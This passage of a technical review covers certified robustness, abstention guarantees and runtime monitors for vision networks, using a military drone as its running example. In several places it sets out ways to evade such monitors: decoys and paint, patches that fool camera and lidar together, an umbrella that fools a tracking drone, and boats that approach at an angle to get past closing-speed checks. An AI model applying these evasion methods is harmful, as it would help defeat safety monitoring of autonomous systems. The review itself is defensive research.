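Interval bounds are too loose for most large networks, but randomised smoothing works with any network because it uses only the network's outputs. The system adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and combines the results. Two nearby images produce largely overlapping sets of noisy copies, so their combined results cannot differ much.

Let *p* be the share of noisy copies that a detector accepts, σ the standard deviation of the noise and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If an attacker moves the image by a distance of at most *r*, the share is at most

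$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + r/\sigma\big)$$

For example, if the detector accepts 5% of the noisy copies of an unknown vehicle's image, σ is 0.5 and *r* is 0.25, the attacker can raise the share to at most 13%. A detector that accepts an image only when most copies pass will therefore keep flagging this vehicle. The distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so the attacker can make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to many.

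The system cannot average over every possible noise pattern, so it estimates the average from a large sample, which leaves a small chance that the guarantee is wrong. ROSS also scores noisy copies of the input, but Stoica and colleagues describe its resistance as empirical and do not certify it.

*Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Franco, Korth and colleagues, 2023) combines smoothing with ProoD. The resulting system, DISTRO, keeps ProoD's discriminator and puts a denoiser, a generative network trained to remove random noise from images, in front of ProoD's classifier. Certifying one image by smoothing required 10,000 noisy copies, with a 0.1% chance of error.

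On CIFAR-10, the reported "guaranteed" AUROC for a smoothing-based method is 89%, compared with 52% for ProoD. But the 89% is not a minimum in the way ProoD's interval-based guarantees are. Any image the method could not certify was given a score of 0, the least familiar score possible. An unfamiliar image without a certificate therefore counted as detected, although an attacker might have been able to raise its score. The certified distance also varied from image to image and could be close to zero.

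### Certified and adversarially trained detectors compared

Franco and colleagues also tested ATOM and ACET, two detectors trained partly on attacked outliers. ACET trains the classifier to have low confidence on the attacked images. All figures are for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, averaged over several collections of unfamiliar images. A guarantee of 0% means that no proof exists, not that an attack will always succeed.

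| Detector | Classifier accuracy | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, attacked | AUROC, guaranteed | FPR95, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACET | 91.5% | 97.2% | 93.0% | 0% | 100% |
| ATOM | 92.3% | 98.8% | 44.7% | 0% | 100% |
| GOOD | 90.1% | 93.1% | 78.1% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| ProoD | 95.5% | 98.7% | 64.2% | 59.6% | 100% |
| DISTRO | 95.5% | 98.7% | 83.2% | 59.5% | 100% |

ACET's results under attack vary widely between tests, which makes its apparent clear lead less reliable. With house numbers as the unfamiliar images and the same budget, its AUROC under attack was 88.0% in Bitterwolf and colleagues' experiments but 4.6% in Meinke and colleagues', which used a different network and different training outliers. When Franco and colleagues retrained all the methods on one type of network, ACET's average fell from 93.0% to 65.2%. A certificate removes the doubt about whether a stronger attack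 exists, but it too applies only to the specific trained network.

DISTRO's denoiser raised AUROC under attack from 64.2% to 83.2% but did not improve the guarantee, which comes from ProoD's discriminator. Some of the gain may be illusory, because the denoiser's randomness makes it harder for standard attacks to follow the gradient.

The last column matters most for a deployed system, because its threshold is fixed. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, ProoD's certificate does not rule out an attacker getting every unfamiliar image accepted. The attacks that Franco and colleagues tried got 86% of unfamiliar images past ProoD and 35% past DISTRO. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no method they knew of could guarantee a useful limit on misses at this threshold. Engineers could raise the threshold until the guarantee becomes useful, but the detector would then flag far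 more than 5% of familiar images.

### Monitors that provably ignore small changes

The same interval arithmetic can protect monitors of neuron activation patterns from forced alarms. In *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng (2020) builds the monitor from the range of values each neuron could take after any change of up to Δ to a training image. If a neuron's value could range from 0.5 to 1.1 and the cutoff for "on" is 0.8, the monitor stores both "on" and "off" for that neuron. If the neuron before it is always on and the one after it is always off, the monitor treats both 110 and 100 as familiar.

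An alarm therefore proves that no training image lies within Δ of the input. An attacker who starts with a training image cannot set off the monitor by changing it by Δ or less. The proof does not cover a new photograph of an ordinary truck, which may be further than Δ from every training image even before anyone tampers with it.

Cheng tested the monitor on a laboratory race track, where a network plotted a path from camera images. The new construction reduced false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of images. At 20 frames a second, false alarms would fall from about 446 to 90 an hour. The monitor still detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as before. But some of the monitors with no false alarms hardly ever raised an alarm.

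*Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested a detector with a certified false-alarm rate against an attacker who moved each unfamiliar input's features towards those of the nearest familiar example. Moving them a quarter of the way reduced the detection rate from 61.5% to 21.6%, and three-quarters of the way reduced it to 0.4%. The average false-alarm rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.8%, and the certificate held throughout.

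### Conformal prediction under attack

Conformal prediction uses the same ranking argument as a conformal alarm, but outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. As with the alarm, the guarantee does not cover inputs that an attacker has altered. Robust conformal prediction extends the guarantee to changes within a budget, usually by calculating how far an attacker could shift the score and allowing for that shift.

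*Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses networks with a known Lipschitz constant *L*, so moving the input by a distance *r* changes the output by at most *L* × *r*. The idea would also work for a conformal alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off when strangeness exceeds 0.70, *L* is 5 and an attacker can move the input by at most 0.02. The attacker can then add at most 0.10 to an ordinary frame's strangeness, so raising the limit to 0.80 keeps the false-alarm guarantee under attack. But the detector would then miss an unfamiliar vehicle with a strangeness of 0.75, even if nobody had tampered with the image.

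On ImageNet, with a budget of 0.02 and a target of 90%, the prediction sets of Massena and colleagues contained the right label 97.4% of the time but had an average of 111 labels out of 1,000. A rival method based on smoothing returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which satisfies the guarantee but gives the user no information. Massena and colleagues also found a mathematical mistake in an earlier guarantee about how ordinary conformal prediction performs under attack, and later work had repeated the mistake.

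Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, guaranteed coverage for changes up to a distance of 0.25 with a single noisy copy of each image. They apply the smoothing formula to the whole conformal procedure instead of to each score. To guarantee 90% coverage under attack with a noise level of 0.5, engineers calibrate for 96.3% coverage on unaltered inputs. The prediction sets were about as small as those from *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025), which needed roughly 70 to 110 noisy copies per image. With a large model, processing 5,000 ImageNet images took under three minutes, while the earlier method took almost six hours with 128 copies. The guarantee is an average over inputs and over the random noise, and an attacker who knows the noise in advance can break it.

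### Cheaper certificates for live images

Much of the recent progress has been in speed. A drone that used ordinary smoothing with 2,000 copies of each frame would have to run its network 40,000 times a second to certify 20 frames per second. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, replace most of that work with a quick test. They calibrate it so that, on average, at most 5% of inputs are wrongly approved, meaning that the test approves them even though an attacker has changed their label. On ImageNet, at a distance of 0.14, full smoothing certified 70% of images and the quick test approved 56%. The quick test needs one pass through the network, plus 50 to choose the label.

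These certificates apply to the image the system receives, so engineers don't need to have examined it beforehand. If that image has a full smoothing certificate for a distance of 0.14, every image within that distance gets the same label, including the attacker's original. The quick test's 5% limit is weaker because it assumes that the original came from the same source as the calibration images, so it does not cover an unfamiliar vehicle. Even a full certificate proves only that the label is stable, so an image of a combine harvester can be certified with the wrong label "military vehicle".

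A novelty detector could use the same approach by accepting a frame only if every image within the budget would also pass. No small change could then turn a flagged image into an accepted one, even if engineers had never tested that image. But the detector would still miss any unfamiliar object that passes unaltered. It would also flag more ordinary frames, probably many more with a discriminator like ProoD's, because training tightened that discriminator's bounds only around outliers.

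### A pixel budget and a physical opponent

The certified distances are tiny compared with the effect of physical changes on an image. A standard ImageNet input has 150,528 brightness values, so a distance of 0.14 spread evenly over them changes each by less than a tenth of one brightness level. Turning a single pixel from black to white moves the image by 1.73, which is more than any of the certified distances. In the drone's picture, a seven-metre truck covers roughly 2,900 pixels. Repainting it so that every colour value changes by half the brightness range moves the image by about 46, more than 180 times the largest certified distance.

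A limit on how much each pixel can change is poorly suited to physical attacks such as paint or stickers. ProoD's limit of 0.01 allows a faint change everywhere, but a sticker changes a few pixels by far more than that. Meinke and colleagues report that their guarantees also extend to 8/255 (about 0.03), which is still a faint change.

Certifying against larger changes wouldn't help with a good decoy, because the decoy's unaltered image already has a high familiarity score. A certificate gives an upper limit on the score over a set that includes the unaltered image, so the limit can't be lower than the decoy's own score. A certificate for an unfamiliar vehicle's score also can't stop an opponent from hiding the vehicle under a net.

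These guarantees fit an opponent who can edit the data stream but keeps the edits small, usually because a person might notice a larger change. If no one is watching a drone's video, the opponent can replace the whole frame.

*Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) suggests another approach, for software that looks for attacks in network traffic. The method computes the score from a representation that the attacker's permitted changes don't affect, rather than limiting how far those changes can shift the score. The guarantee is then exact, however large the changes are. Doing the same for the drone would require measurements that paint, netting and plywood cannot alter.

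## Guarantees for arbitrary inputs when the system may abstain

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a guarantee that holds for any test inputs, even those chosen by a white-box attacker with unlimited computing power. It therefore applies when an attacker replaces the whole frame, whereas a certificate for small changes does not. The system must be able to abstain, and it must see a whole batch of inputs before it decides which ones to label.

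### Why the detector has to move last

If engineers finalize both the classifier and the detector before the drone takes off, an opponent who finds one vehicle that the classifier mislabels and the detector accepts can keep sending it. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that something similar can happen by accident. A classifier trained on lung scans from before 2019 has no examples of COVID-19 in its training data, and scans of the new disease may each look normal but be suspicious as a group.

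A learner can notice such a group if it sees the batch before choosing what to reject. The guarantee therefore depends on the order of moves:

1. The learner trains a classifier on *n* labelled examples from the normal source.
2. The opponent receives *n* fresh normal inputs and replaces as many as they like with anything at all. They know the training data, the classifier, the correct labels and the code of the rejection algorithm.
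3. The learner examines the resulting batch, without labels, and decides which inputs to reject.

The algorithm uses no randomness, so the opponent can work out in advance which inputs it will reject from any batch. The guarantee still holds, because every extra copy of an error makes the error easier to find.

An algorithm that sees the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs still needs the option to abstain. If every training photograph showed the same truck, no algorithm could reliably label a combine harvester, however many unlabelled pictures of harvesters it had.

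### The Rejectron algorithm

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, assumes that the correct labels follow a fixed rule from a known class of candidate rules. Their simplest example is the class of intervals on a line. Suppose a vehicle is military if its length lies between two unknown limits, and civilian otherwise. The military vehicles in the training data are 7 to 10 metres long, and the civilian ones are all shorter than 5 metres or longer than 14. Rejectron then works as follows:

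1. Pick a rule *h* that fits all the training labels, say "military from 7 to 10 metres".
2. Among all the rules that fit the training labels, find the one that disagrees with *h* on the most test inputs not yet rejected.
3. If they disagree on no more than a share ε of the batch, stop and use *h* to label everything that remains.
4. Otherwise, reject every input on which the two rules disagree, and return to step 2.

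Suppose the opponent fills 30 of the 100 places in a batch with an 11-metre missile launcher, which *h* labels civilian, and two ordinary vehicles are 6 metres long. The widest interval that fits the training data runs from just over 5 metres to just under 14, so it disagrees with *h* on all 32 inputs. Because this exceeds ε, set at 5%, Rejectron rejects everything in the two gaps. No other interval that fits the training data disagrees with *h* outside those gaps, so the remaining labels are all correct. If only three inputs had fallen in the gaps, the algorithm would have stopped immediately, with at most three errors.

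When the training data contains no military vehicles, the task is closer to novelty detection. *h* labels everything civilian, but the true military range could lie between any two neighbouring training lengths. If 40 copies of an 8.37-metre launcher fall between training examples at 8.36 and 8.38 metres, a rule that places the military range in that gap disagrees with *h* on all 40, and Rejectron rejects the lengths in the gap. This rejects few ordinary vehicles, because their lengths are spread over many such gaps.

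Errors stay low because the true rule fits the training labels, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. If *h* were wrong on more than a fraction ε of the batch, the true rule would disagree with it on that many inputs, and the algorithm could not have stopped.

Rejectron also rejects few normal inputs. All the candidates agree with *h* on the training data, so it never rejects a training input. Each round removes more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. If a combination of so few simple rules rejects none of the training inputs, it will probably reject few new normal inputs.

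### The bound and what it permits

The bound depends on the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of points that a class of rules can label in every possible way. For intervals, *d* is 2. An interval can include both of two points, neither, or either one alone, but it cannot include the outer two of three points and leave out the middle one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the share of the batch that Rejectron accepts and mislabels is at most

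$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}$$

and so is the share of the original normal inputs that it would reject. Apart from the logarithm, this shrinks as √(*d*/*n*). For intervals with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 test inputs and a δ of 1%, the limit is 7.6%. With a million of each, it is 0.9%.

Engineers can reduce errors by allowing more normal inputs to be rejected, or the reverse. With 10,000 examples, setting ε to 1% guarantees at most 1% errors, but Rejectron may then reject up to 57% of normal inputs. These are worst-case limits, and typical results could be much better.

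Ordinary learning without an opponent has an error of order *d*/*n*. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some classes of rules, the error must fall much more slowly as data accumulates when there is an opponent, and that the learner needs a large test batch as well as a large training set.

The bound is of little direct use for a neural network. A network's VC dimension, *d*, grows with its number of weights and can reach the millions. If *d* is one million, reducing the limit to 5% would take about 29 billion labelled examples and as many test inputs.

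No useful limit applies to rejections of the opponent's own inputs, since many of them ought to be rejected. The total variation distance, which limits detection, gives a relative limit here. If normal inputs come from a source *P* and test inputs from *Q*, then

$$\text{rejection rate on } Q \le \text{rejection rate on } P + TV(P,Q)$$

This two-source setting is called PQ learning. In the batch version, the share of inputs the opponent replaced takes the place of the distance. In the example with 10,000 inputs, an opponent who replaces 30% of the batch can therefore raise the rejection rate to at most 37.6%.

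### Results with handwritten letters and deep networks

Goldwasser and colleagues tested the idea on eight lower-case handwritten letters. After training a classifier on 56,000 images, they found one misclassified image of each letter and made 3,000 copies of each image, changing one pixel in each copy by at most four brightness levels. The test set was half these copies and half ordinary letters.

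SelectiveNet, a network trained to abstain when unsure, fixes its rejection rule before it sees the test set. Its error rate was 0.02% on ordinary letters and 76.8% on the adversarial test, which included repeated copies. When capital letters replaced the copies, its error rate was only 0.81%. A rule fixed in advance could therefore handle a natural change in the inputs and still fail when an adversary repeated inputs.

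The alternative was a simplified version of URejectron, a variant of Rejectron that needs no training labels to decide what to reject. It trained a classifier to tell training images from test images, and rejected any image that clearly came from the test set. With a suitable threshold, it made few errors and rejected few ordinary letters in both tests. But thousands of near-identical copies are easy for such a method to detect, and the opponent did not try to disguise them.

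In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) ran URejectron with a deep network on photographs of traffic signs and tested it against more varied attacks. It worked as intended against images altered by projected gradient descent, but it failed to reject images from another standard attack, which caused many errors. It also rejected every image in a set with harmless changes, such as slightly higher brightness, even though the classifier had labelled them all correctly. Neither failure contradicts the theorem, which assumes a class of limited VC dimension and an exact search for the best rule, neither of which training a deep network provides. The theorem also allows altered inputs to be rejected.

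Later work returned to small changes. In *Two Heads are Better than One*, Palumbo, Guo and colleagues (2023) combined learning from the test batch with a rule that rejects images close to the classifier's decision boundary. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they report 73.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 66.6% for the best earlier method. Their figure counts rejecting an altered image as a success, and it is a measured result against the attacks they tried.

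### Putting a price on abstention

Goldwasser and colleagues limit errors and rejections separately. In *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) instead assign a penalty of 1 to each error and a smaller fixed penalty α to each abstention. Their algorithm chooses abstentions to minimize the largest total penalty that any rule fitting the training labels could imply for the batch.

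Suppose all the training vehicles are civilian, and 30 test vehicles each fall into a different gap between training lengths. Each abstention adds α = 0.1 to the loss, and each error adds 1. Any one of the 30 could be military, but an interval of military lengths can cover only one gap without contradicting the training data. Labelling them all civilian therefore gives a loss of at most 1, whereas abstaining on all of them gives a loss of 3. If all 30 fell into the same gap, every civilian label could be wrong, and the loss could reach 30, while abstaining would still give a loss of 3.

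The expected average cost per input is at most

$$\alpha\,TV(P,Q) + \frac{2d\log_2 3n}{n}$$

For intervals, with 10,000 examples, an α of 0.1 and a distance of 0.3, this is 3.6%. The second term shrinks at the fast rate of ordinary learning. The earlier lower bound does not apply, because the algorithm minimises the cost on the batch it receives and has no separate limit on rejecting normal inputs. Kalai and Kanade prove a similar result for an opponent who can replace any test inputs they choose. Their algorithm does nearly as well as a system that knows which inputs are fake and abstains on exactly those.

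The method needs a realistic value of α. If the drone's fallback leaves the road open to a whole convoy, abstaining may do more harm than an error, in which case the best policy under this formula would be never to abstain.

### The computing cost

Rejectron relies on a subroutine that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any labelled dataset, even one with deliberately wrong labels. This problem is NP-hard for many simple classes of rules, so no known method solves every case efficiently. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replaced it with a somewhat easier task, learning when only one of the two kinds of error matters. They also proved that PQ learning is exactly as hard as this task, so any easier approach would require extra assumptions.

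One such assumption is that the training data follow a convenient distribution, such as a standard normal distribution. For data of this kind, *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (Goel, Shetty and colleagues, 2024) gave the first PQ algorithms whose running time does not grow exponentially with the number of measurements per input. For rules that split the inputs with a flat boundary, and labels that may contain errors, the running time is the number of measurements raised to a power of roughly 1/ε⁴. At an ε of 10%, that power is about 10,000, so the running time is polynomial but impractically long. Camera images also do not follow a normal distribution.

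Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that rejecting a whole batch when something looks wrong is no easier than rejecting inputs one by one, if the training data can have any distribution. An efficient method for rejecting whole batches can be turned into one for rejecting single inputs, so the known obstacles apply to both. They also show that, for flat boundaries, a learner can avoid these obstacles by asking for the labels of inputs it chooses before it sees the test batch.

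### Inputs that arrive one at a time

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider it unrealistic in many applications to have the whole test set in advance. In their model, inputs arrive one at a time, and an adversary can insert any number of its own inputs among the normal ones. The learner labels each input or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Every wrong label counts as an error, but an abstention counts only if the input was normal.

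When the learner knows the distribution of normal inputs, the guarantees are remarkably strong. The latest algorithm, from Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, keeps a set *V* of the rules that still fit all the labels so far. It measures the remaining uncertainty by

$$\Theta(V) = \sum_{k=0}^{d} \beta^k \rho_k(V)$$

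where $\rho_k(V)$ is the probability that the rules in *V* can label *k* random normal inputs in every possible way, and β is a weight that the designer chooses. For each new input, the algorithm computes what Θ would become under either label. If both values would stay large, it abstains. Otherwise it predicts the label with the larger value, so a mistake leaves the smaller one and cuts Θ by at least a quarter. Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)^*d* and cannot fall below 1, which limits the number of mistakes. With a *d* of 2 and a million inputs, setting β to a million gives at most 96 mistakes and an average of at most two unnecessary abstentions, however many inputs the opponent inserts.

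A learner does much worse when it doesn't know the normal distribution. *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, 2026) proves this with an opponent who divides the rounds into blocks, each with inputs from a different source. With 10,000 rounds, there would be about 100 blocks. Only one block is normal, and nothing in the data reveals which. A learner that always abstains does so unnecessarily throughout the normal block, while one that predicts risks mistakes in every block, and mistakes in one block teach it nothing about the next. Over *T* rounds, mistakes and unnecessary abstentions must total at least order √*T*.

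*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) gave the first method for this harder case that works for every class with a finite VC dimension. Blanchard and colleagues then found the best possible trade-off against an opponent who fixes their inputs in advance. Over $T$ inputs, it allows about $T^a$ mistakes and $dT^{1-a}$ unnecessary abstentions, for any $a$ from 0 up to 1. The table gives the orders of magnitude for a million inputs and $d = 2$, ignoring constant factors.

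| Setting *a* | Mistakes | Unnecessary abstentions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 63,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 63 |

An adaptive attacker, who reacts to the learner's earlier decisions, is harder to handle when the distribution is unknown. The known guarantees then cover only certain classes. For flat boundaries, they include a factor equal to the fifth power of the number of measurements, which is 100,000 for ten measurements. Yu and Blanchard left open whether every class with a finite VC dimension has a useful guarantee against an adaptive attacker.

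### A vehicle or weapon that acts within seconds

The batch guarantee does not suit a drone that has to act on the current frame. At 20 frames a second, collecting 10,000 frames takes over eight minutes. Successive frames also show nearly the same scene, so they are not the independent draws that the theorem assumes.

The sequential algorithms avoid the wait but need the correct labels. Blanchard and colleagues' motivating example is a processor that guesses which branch of a program will run next and soon finds out whether it was right. Their guarantees extend to a learner that sees the correct label only after making a prediction. A drone usually doesn't get even that feedback, because nobody reports what a vehicle was after the drone labels it "civilian truck" and flies on.

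All these guarantees also assume some stable relationship between the input and its label. The main results require a fixed rule that determines the label from the input, and decoys can violate this assumption. If a plywood launcher and a real one produce the same image from high altitude, no rule based on the image can label both correctly. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee for cases where even the best rule is sometimes wrong. If the best rule has a 2% error rate on both normal and test inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that errors and rejections of normal inputs will both stay below 5%.

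An opponent who replaces every input can make the system reject the entire batch without violating the guarantee. The system then makes no labeling errors because it labels nothing, and the damage depends on the fallback used for rejected inputs.

Even a low permitted error rate may be too high for a weapon. A limit of 7.6% on 10,000 inputs allows 760 wrong labels, and under the theorem all of them could fall on the vehicle that matters most. Adding data lowers the permitted rate but not the number of wrong labels allowed. At a million inputs, the limit is 0.9%, which allows about 9,200.

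### Review after the mission and data from many vehicles

The method fits better when people have time to inspect a batch. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running it daily on images that a content filter has already handled, and sending the rejected ones to human reviewers. A drone unit could do the same with the day's recordings. False rejections would then take up analysts' time instead of aborting a flight, so engineers could accept more of them to reduce errors. With a million inputs and the interval rule, for example, they could limit errors to 0.1% while rejecting at most 8.4% of normal inputs.

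Pooling recordings from many vehicles could also reveal repetition that doesn't appear in any single vehicle's data. If 200 drones each pass one launcher with the same misleading paint, each records at most one odd picture, but the pooled batch contains a cluster of up to 200. Choosing well-separated frames from different flights would bring the data closer to independent draws. The algorithm only has to reject the cluster if it exceeds the permitted share of errors, so an opponent could stay below the limit by using the paint sparingly.

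Engineers could load the resulting rejection rule into the drones for the next day. The PQ guarantee also covers future inputs, at up to twice the chosen error rate, as long as they come from the same source as the pooled batch. An opponent who changes the paint overnight breaks that condition, and the new pattern can work until the next review.

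## Checks that do not rely on unfamiliarity

Fresh paint changes how a launcher looks, but not its size, its engine heat or how fast it can drive. A runtime monitor can check such properties directly, without testing whether the image resembles the training data, and each check adds something the opponent has to control. The drone's monitor might compare the camera with a second sensor, measure how a vehicle moves, or take an unexpected action and check whether the image changes in response.

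### Comparing sensors

Suppose the drone carries a thermal camera beside its ordinary one. The network outputs "military vehicle, 96%", and the monitor checks the same spot in the thermal image. If the spot is as cold as the field around it, the monitor rejects the label. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) proposes this check to protect self-driving cars against mirrors that make a lidar (a laser range sensor) detect an obstacle that isn't there. A thermal camera pointed at the false obstacle's apparent location would record only the background temperature.

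Many vehicles instead fuse their sensors, merging all the data into a single answer. Fusion can fail even when only one sensor is disturbed. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) disturbed one sensor at a time in five published camera-radar systems. Blurring or distorting the camera images badly damaged both object detection and distance estimates, even though the radar data was intact. Disturbing the radar usually did less harm. They attribute the difference to the systems' heavy reliance on the camera, whose data is much denser. They recommend comparing the sensors explicitly and estimating how reliable each one is.

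Sensors also disagree when there is no attack. In poor light, a camera can miss a real obstacle that the lidar detects, and *Seeing is Deceiving* warns that a crude check would discard the obstacle as a phantom. The system could be designed to stop at every disagreement, but an attacker could then force it to stop by blinding one sensor.

### Objects built to fool two sensors

A camera check and a thermal check that each miss 10% of decoys will together miss only 1% if their misses are independent. They may not be, because a decoy builder prepares one object for both sensors. If the decoys that fool the camera are also the ones with heaters to fool the thermal sensor, the combined miss rate is still 10%.

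Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, tested the assumption that an attacker can't fool every sensor at once. They altered an object's shape, because shape affects both the camera image and the lidar's measurements. They moved points on the surface of a computer model of an object, such as a traffic cone, until the driving software stopped detecting it, then 3D-printed the result. In a miniature test with real sensors, the object went undetected by both camera and lidar 85% to 90% of the time at 20 random positions. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one. The researchers assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the software.

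Ordinary and infrared cameras have a similar weakness. *CDUPatch* (2025) uses a learned model to predict how a coloured pattern will look in infrared, so that one printed patch can target both. In physical tests from a range of angles and against several backgrounds, detectors that used both kinds of image failed to find a car carrying the patch, although the effect varied with distance and patch size.

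An opponent can also invent an object that appears in the data from two sensors. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, inserted matching false pedestrians and cars into the camera and lidar data of 400 recorded scenes, and the detection network, PointPillars, detected 342 of them (85.5%). They simulated the data that a projector and a lidar spoofer might produce, but built neither device. A real attack would have to align both signals in space and to within roughly a tenth of a second. PointPillars was designed for lidar data, so the result is weak evidence that the false camera image contributed anything.

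### Checking size and motion

A monitor that knows its distance from an object can work out the object's size. If *p* is the object's length in pixels, *d* its distance and *f* the camera's focal length in pixels, its true length is

$$s = \frac{p\,d}{f}$$

In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,280 pixels, a seven-metre truck seen from 100 metres and a 1.4-metre model seen from 20 metres both span about 90 pixels. An altimeter reading of 20 metres would show that the model is too small to be a real truck, but this check would not detect a full-sized plywood truck.

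An object's movement is harder for an attacker to fake than its size. *That Person Moves Like A Car*, by Man, Muller and colleagues, presents PercepGuard, a monitor that receives only the box the vision system draws around an object in successive frames. A second network predicts the object's class from the box's shape and movement, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction differs from the vision system's label. With a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, PercepGuard caught up to 99% of patch attacks that weren't designed to evade it and 85.6% of adaptive ones. The adaptive patches changed the box as well as the label, for instance by making a car's wide box tall and thin like a person's.

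Adding the observing car's speed and its speed relative to the object to the monitor's inputs raised detection of adaptive attacks to 99% in simulation. An object classified as a person is implausible if it keeps pace with fast traffic, regardless of the shape of its bounding box. On real roads, with the patterns shown on a screen or by a projector, the monitor detected 43 of 45 attacks.

*VOGUES* (Muller, Man and colleagues, 2024) checks the parts of an object as well as its outline, and reports that adaptive attacks needed changes 30 times stronger than those in earlier work on attacking trackers. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes a printed umbrella for attacking drones that follow a person. The pattern makes the tracked box shrink, and the drone flies closer to compensate. The umbrella's designers made the false box, body pose and movement agree with one another to evade checks like those in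 *VOGUES*. One printed surface can supply all of these cues because they come from one camera.

### Disguised boats on radar

Radar can measure motion independently of the camera. Reifschneider (2026), in *When appearance and motion disagree*, studied explosive uncrewed boats that pass for fishing or pleasure craft as they approach a port. Printed hull patterns hid a boat from the camera in up to 29% of attempts, but none of 420 attempts changed a hostile label to a harmless one. A hidden boat is easy to flag because it still leaves a radar track with no matching camera detection. A physically disguised boat leaves a radar track that matches a camera detection labeled harmless, so Reifschneider assumed that the disguise had worked and checked the boat's motion.

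The speed check flags a boat that is fast for its labelled type, and the closing check flags one that approaches the protected site faster than 95% of harmless boats of that type do. For boats labelled as recreational that headed straight in at 15 to 20 knots (28 to 37 km/h) from within four nautical miles, the closing check flagged 94% to 95% and the speed check about 12%. A Mahalanobis score fitted to similar motion data flagged only about 10%. These boats are probably ordinary in most respects other than how fast they approach the site, and a general measure of unfamiliarity gives that one difference too little weight.

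An informed opponent can lower a boat's closing speed by approaching at an angle, because closing speed is the boat's speed multiplied by the cosine of the angle. At 20 knots and 60 degrees off the direct line, a boat closes at only 10 knots, and the speed and closing checks together flagged 27% of these runs. Going faster to make up the time sets off the speed check. Turning towards the target at the last mile sets off the closing check, but the median warning is only half a minute.

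Using the same limits for every type of boat lowered detection of the direct approaches by only three to five percentage points, so most of the protection came from measuring motion and little from the label. The two checks together also flagged 12.3% of harmless recreational approaches. The study simulated the attacks and used position reports broadcast by real vessels in place of radar.

The drone would gain less from such a check, because a launcher disguised as a lorry can drive like a lorry and a parked decoy doesn't move at all.

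### Active challenges

In an active challenge, the system does something unpredictable and checks that its sensor data changes accordingly. This counters replay because a recording can't reflect events that happened after it was made. The drone might, for example, switch an infrared lamp on or off at random in each frame. Over 20 frames, or one second, an old recording with its own random flashes would match by luck about once in a million attempts (1 in 2^20). If the monitor tolerates up to three wrong frames to allow for glare, the chance rises to 0.13%.

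The flashes show only that the picture is live. The stealthy attack described earlier, which shifted a simulated car's live images sideways, would leave the flashes intact. An opponent who controls the data stream and can react within one frame could also copy the flashes into a false image. The flashes would not expose a physical fake such as a plywood truck either, because the lamp would light it just as it lights a real one.

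Changing viewpoint tests whether the scene has depth. If the drone is 100 metres up and moves 20 metres sideways, the roof of a three-metre-high truck shifts against the ground by about 0.6 metres, or eight pixels in the earlier example. The test would catch a truck painted on a tarpaulin, which wouldn't shift, but not a plywood one of the right height. Wind, vibration and a moving target would make the shift harder to measure than this simple geometry suggests.

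Another kind of challenge needs fewer resources and tests the network instead of the scene. *MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) alters each camera image and runs the steering network again. If the original image produces a turn of five degrees to the left, its mirror image should produce a turn of five degrees to the right. Slight blurring or dimming should hardly change the steering angle. The monitor raises an alarm when the new angle is too far from the expected one. In the best results on a small physical car, it detected 65% of external anomalies, such as fog, and all internal ones, such as a network trained on wrong labels.

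This method doesn't counter replay, because the monitor alters the image after it arrives, and a genuine recording responds to the alterations like any other image. It also accepts any wrong answer that stays the same when the image is altered, and physical attack patterns already have to work under changes in light and sharpness.

### Predicting danger instead of unfamiliarity

Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect novelty detector and found that it still let errors through. They argue that out-of-distribution detection is the wrong target and that a monitor should be judged by how many of the network's wrong answers it stops, a goal they call out-of-model-scope detection. Unlike unfamiliarity, error is clearly defined whenever the test images have correct labels.

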